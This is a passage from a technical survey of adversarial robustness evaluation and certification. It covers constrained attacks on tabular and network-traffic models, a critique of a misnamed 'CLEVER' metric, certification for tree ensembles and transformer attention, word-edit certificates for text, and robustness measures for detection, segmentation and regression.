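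Other constraints link columns or restrict their values. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, notes, for example, that transaction amounts must stay positive and that loan fields may have to satisfy arithmetic relationships. An attack that ignores such rules can produce invalid records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack pushed the one-hot coordinates for a state as high as 247,739, when the only valid values are 0 and 1. A constrained version of the attack kept the records valid and took little extra time.

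Constraints affect upper and lower bounds differently. Suppose that x₂ in the linear example from the opening section can only be 0 or 1. The nearest l-infinity tie was at (9/7, 2/7), a distance of 0.71, but no record can have x₂ = 2/7. The nearest valid tie is at (5/3, 0), a distance of 1. Removing impossible inputs cannot reduce the minimum adversarial distance, so a certificate for the whole ball remains correct, though its radius may be smaller than necessary. An attack gives an upper bound only if the record it finds is valid. Accuracy under an unconstrained attack can be lower than the true robust accuracy on valid records.

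*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes an attack called CaFA, in which the changed record must satisfy a set of constraints T as well as fool the model and stay within the cost limit. Some constraints, such as the type and range of each column, are known in advance. CaFA also infers relationships between columns from the data and expresses them as combinations of values that no record may contain. It first perturbs the record with a version of PGD, then uses a logic solver to check the result and repair it if necessary. A combination missing from the data could still occur in practice, so the inferred rules may be too strict and cause the attack to miss some valid adversarial examples.

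### A "CLEVER" score without a model

Network traffic has similar constraints, because an arbitrary change to a connection's statistics may describe packets that nobody could send. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked three classifiers that use 30 features of each connection. They acknowledge that their FGSM and PGD attacks produce broken packets.

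They also report a "CLEVER" score for each class of traffic, but its formula is unrelated to the score that Weng and colleagues introduced:

CLEVER_c = (1/(N(N − 1))) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂,

where the sum covers all pairs i ≠ j among N = 100 records of class c. This is the average distance between two records of the same class. It contains no margin, gradient or model, so all three classifiers would get the same score, and so would a classifier that guessed at random.

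Raj and colleagues give scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance traffic, which probes a network for weaknesses, and above 8.0 for brute-force attacks. They scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, so two records drawn at random from the whole dataset would have a root-mean-square distance of √(2 × 30), or about 7.7. Records within a reconnaissance class are therefore very alike, while brute-force records differ about as much as records in general do.

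A low score doesn't imply that a class lies close to a decision boundary, although the paper interprets it that way. A tight cluster can be far from every boundary, and most members of a widely spread class can be right beside one. Attacks did lower the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) more for reconnaissance traffic than for brute-force traffic, by up to 78% and 0.04% respectively. But we can't tell from the average distance how much change a classifier tolerates, or which classifier tolerates more.

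A second metric in the paper, "perturbability", is almost the same average. It uses all of a class's test records instead of 100, and includes each record's zero distance to itself. For the 4,616 vulnerability scans in the test set, those zeros lower the average by about 0.02%. Agreement between the two metrics therefore adds no evidence. One class has only one test record, so it has no pairs to average.

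One of the three classifiers was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Raj and colleagues attacked it with examples made on one of their neural networks. With FGSM at a limit of 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the network used to make the examples still had 95.5% accuracy. The forest's F1 score was 0.116. Labeling every record benign would give almost the same scores, 26.9% accuracy and an F1 of 0.114. The attack may have pushed nearly all the records across the same few thresholds.

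### Tree ensembles

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, so its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, like the step function in the opening section. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so loss sensitivity would be zero and CLEVER would return its cap, even for a record next to a boundary. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts only classifiers with gradients for these two metrics. An ER score is still possible in principle with an attack that needs no gradients.

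For a single tree, the exact distance is easy to compute. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the answer is the smallest distance from the record to any box with a different label. In an ensemble, the output depends on which leaf the record reaches in every tree, and the number of combinations of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

ART offers the clique method, which Hongge Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose a record has x = 0.5 and two trees contribute to its margin. The first adds −2 if x is below 0.4 and +3 otherwise. The second adds −2 if x is above 0.6 and +3 otherwise, so the margin is 6. If x can change by up to 0.3, either tree can reach its −2 leaf. Adding the two worst cases gives −4, which doesn't show whether the record is robust. But x can't be below 0.4 and above 0.6 at the same time. The lowest total from two leaves that x can reach together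 is 3 − 2 = 1, which is still positive, so the record is robust at this distance.

The general method treats every leaf as a point in a graph and joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of leaves that are all joined to each other. Boxes have the convenient property that if every pair overlaps, they all share a common region, so some input reaches all the leaves in a clique at once. The calculation then goes like this:

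1. Discard every leaf that the attacker can't reach within the distance being tested.
2. Divide the trees into small groups and list the cliques in each group.
3. Treat each group as one larger tree whose leaves are those cliques, and group these larger trees again if the budget allows.
4. Add up the worst outputs of the final groups. If the total margin is positive, the record is certified.

ART's defaults limit cliques to two leaves and use two levels of grouping, so the bound accounts for conflicts among up to four trees at a time. Larger groups give a tighter bound but take longer. The function tries ten distances by default and returns the average certified distance, along with the share of records it couldn't certify at the starting distance.

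Exact verification of tree ensembles is possible but slow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) solved the problem as a mixed-integer program and found that the time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. On one small dataset, however, depth had no clear effect.

Some tree certificates use a different distance. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) certifies ensembles in a metric based on the paths that records take through the trees, and states that the certificate does not establish robustness to arbitrary changes in the raw features. A tiny change to a feature can alter the path if it crosses a threshold, while a much larger change that stays between two thresholds leaves the path the same.

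### Why attention has no global slope limit

Transformers have usable gradients, but their attention layers complicate Lipschitz certificates. An attention layer replaces each token (a vector that stands for a word, part of a word or image patch) with a weighted average over the sequence. The weights also depend on the tokens, which makes the layer's slope unbounded.

Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, a and b, and all the layer's learned weights are 1. The first token's attention scores are a·a and a·b. A softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of a and b. At a = 0 both weights are 1/2, and the slope of the output with respect to a is

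1/2 + b²/4.

The 1/2 is the direct effect of a on the average. The other term arises because changing a also shifts weight between two values that are b apart. The slope is 1.5 when b is 2, 25.5 when b is 10 and about 2,500 when b is 100. No constant bounds the slope for every b, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

A Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this condition is not very limiting in practice, because the input space is finite. That is a reasonable argument that the constant exists, but a certificate also needs the constant to be small.

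Luo and colleagues collect three local bounds. For 100 tokens, inputs within distance 10 of the origin and weight norms of 1, a bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) is about 2 million and one by Castin and colleagues (2024) is about 3,500. The first grows with the square of the number of tokens and the second only with its square root. Still, multiplying a constant of 3,500 across twelve layers gives more than 10⁴², which would make any certified distance negligible.

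The third bound, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), depends on the attention weights and is smaller when each token attends almost entirely to one other token. As the survey states it, the bound uses the weights at a single input, so a certificate would need the bound's largest value over the whole ball around that input.

Another option is to change the layer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe versions that replace the product of tokens with a negative squared distance or a scaled cosine similarity. The bound for the squared-distance version still gets worse as the sequence gets longer. As far as they know, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs better suited to stabilising training. (Linear bounds and randomized smoothing don't need a global constant, so they can still certify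 transformers.)

### Differential attention

Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂ to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the subtraction also makes a model easier to attack. If the gradients of A₁ and A₂ have the same length and λ is 0.8, the gradient of A₁ − λA₂ is 1.8 times as long as either one when they point in opposite directions, but only 0.2 times as long when they point in the same direction.

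The experiments covered only image models. They measured how often the two gradients opposed each other, how often attacks changed the label, and the steepest slope found with random noise of up to 8/255. The models with differential attention had higher slope estimates and were mostly easier to attack, though not at every limit. With four layers on Tiny ImageNet, PGD at 1/255 succeeded on 28.2% of images for differential attention and 23.1% for standard attention. At 4/255, standard attention was slightly easier to attack, with a success rate of 64.9% compared with 63.2%.

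The slope estimates were also a poor guide to choosing a depth that resists small attacks. As the researchers added differential attention layers, the average estimated slope per layer rose, but attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often. Both can happen because an average over layers is not the slope of the whole network and leaves out the margin.

Like CLEVER's, these estimates come from sampling, so they can't support certificates. The paper's theoretical comparison of certified radii is also flawed, because its proof treats the gradient norm at the input as an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, when it is a lower bound.

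### Distances between texts

Language models turn words into vectors called embeddings, so norms and gradients are available, but almost none of the points in a ball around an embedding are words. Suppose the nearest words to "good" are "bad", at distance 0.7, and "fine", at 0.9. A certificate with radius 0.5 covers no word changes. A certificate with radius 1 covers "fine", but it also guarantees that a review keeps its label when "good" becomes "bad". Embeddings often place opposites close together because those words occur in similar contexts. Inserting a word also moves every later word by one position, so a single edit can change most of the vectors in the sequence.

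Certificates deeper inside the network are even harder to relate to words. *WARP* (2026) repairs a transformer's errors on chosen texts and certifies a radius of at least γ/(2L) around each text's hidden representation, the vector that the earlier layers produce. Here γ is a margin that the repair enforces, and L is a Lipschitz bound for the remaining layers. With γ = 1 and L = 10, the radius is 0.05. Checking whether this radius covers a particular word change requires running the earlier layers on the new text, and it would be almost as easy to run the whole network and read the label.

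A more useful certificate is defined by the number of changed words. A 20-word text with eight permitted substitutes per word has 596,001 versions with at most three words changed. Checking them all would be slow but possible. If all 20 words can change, there are about 10¹⁹ versions, so a proof has to cover them without running the model on each one.

*CluCERT* (2025) adapts randomized smoothing to this problem and applies it to ChatGPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. It draws 1,000 versions of each input, replacing words with substitutes from a dictionary of synonyms, nearby embeddings and specialist word lists. It reports certified accuracy by the number of words changed, on tasks that include sentiment, news topics and school mathematics problems. The certificates cover only word substitutions, not inserted words or rewritten sentences.

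Randomly deleting words allows certificates for insertions and deletions as well. Suppose a smoothed classifier deletes each word with probability 0.9, classifies what remains and takes a vote over many repetitions. If an attacker changes r words, all of them are deleted with probability 0.9ʳ, and the attack then has no effect. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − 0.9ʳ of the votes. If the correct label has 95% of the votes, it keeps its majority as long as 1 − 0.9ʳ is below 0.45, which holds for up to five substitutions, insertions or deletions in total.

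The drawback is that the classifier receives, on average, only two words of a 20-word text, compared with 100 words of a 1,000-word text. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. Its certificates cover edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

Brau and colleagues describe a deterministic alternative by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which bounds how much one edit can change each layer's output. If the margin is 3 and one edit can lower it by at most 1.2, two edits cannot change the label. This method takes one run of the network instead of a vote.

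Counting edits still doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "not good" is a single edit, but it should change a sentiment classifier's answer. If a certificate guarantees the same answer after this edit, the classifier must get one of the two texts wrong. For open-ended answers from a language model, evaluators also have to decide when two answers count as the same. This is easy for the final number in a mathematics problem but much harder for an essay.

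### Boxes, pixels and numbers

An object detector returns boxes, so a robustness measure has to allow the boxes to move slightly. A common test uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection can count as robust if its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the image.

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues showed in 2020 how to certify this by median smoothing. The detector runs on many noisy copies of the image, and the smoothed detector returns the median of each box coordinate. If an attacker changes the image by an l2 distance of up to σ, the standard deviation of the noise, each median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original outputs. Suppose that range keeps every edge within 3 pixels of the true box. For a box 100 pixels wide and high, the IoU is at least 94²/100², or 0.88. For a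 20-pixel box, it could fall to 14²/20², or 0.49, and fail the test. The method also has to match boxes between noisy copies and allow for copies in which the detector misses the object.

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so each pixel has its own margin and certified radius. The natural summary is the share of pixels that are correct and certified at a given radius. Brau and colleagues report that researchers have recently built Lipschitz-bounded models that segment medical images and provide these radii in a single run.

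The certified share of pixels can understate robustness even when every radius is exact. Suppose an attacker can change the predicted label of one pixel by brightening the image and that of another by darkening it, but can't change both labels at once. Neither pixel is certified, although at least one always keeps its label. Smoothing can overstate robustness, because errors accumulate over pixels. With an error probability of 0.001 for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, up to 50 certificates per image could be wrong on average, unless the method corrects for the number of tests.

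Regression models don't predict a class label, so the user sets a tolerance τ and asks how far the input can move before the prediction changes by more than τ. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, the certified distance is τ/L. This distance is the same for every input if L is a global constant, whereas in classification it also depends on the margin.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared certified distances with those found by PGD on a rotated-digit task. For 82 images, the attack distance was 3.41 times the certified distance on average, so the true distance could be anywhere in a fairly wide range. The average excludes another 18 images for which the attack found nothing within its search limit.
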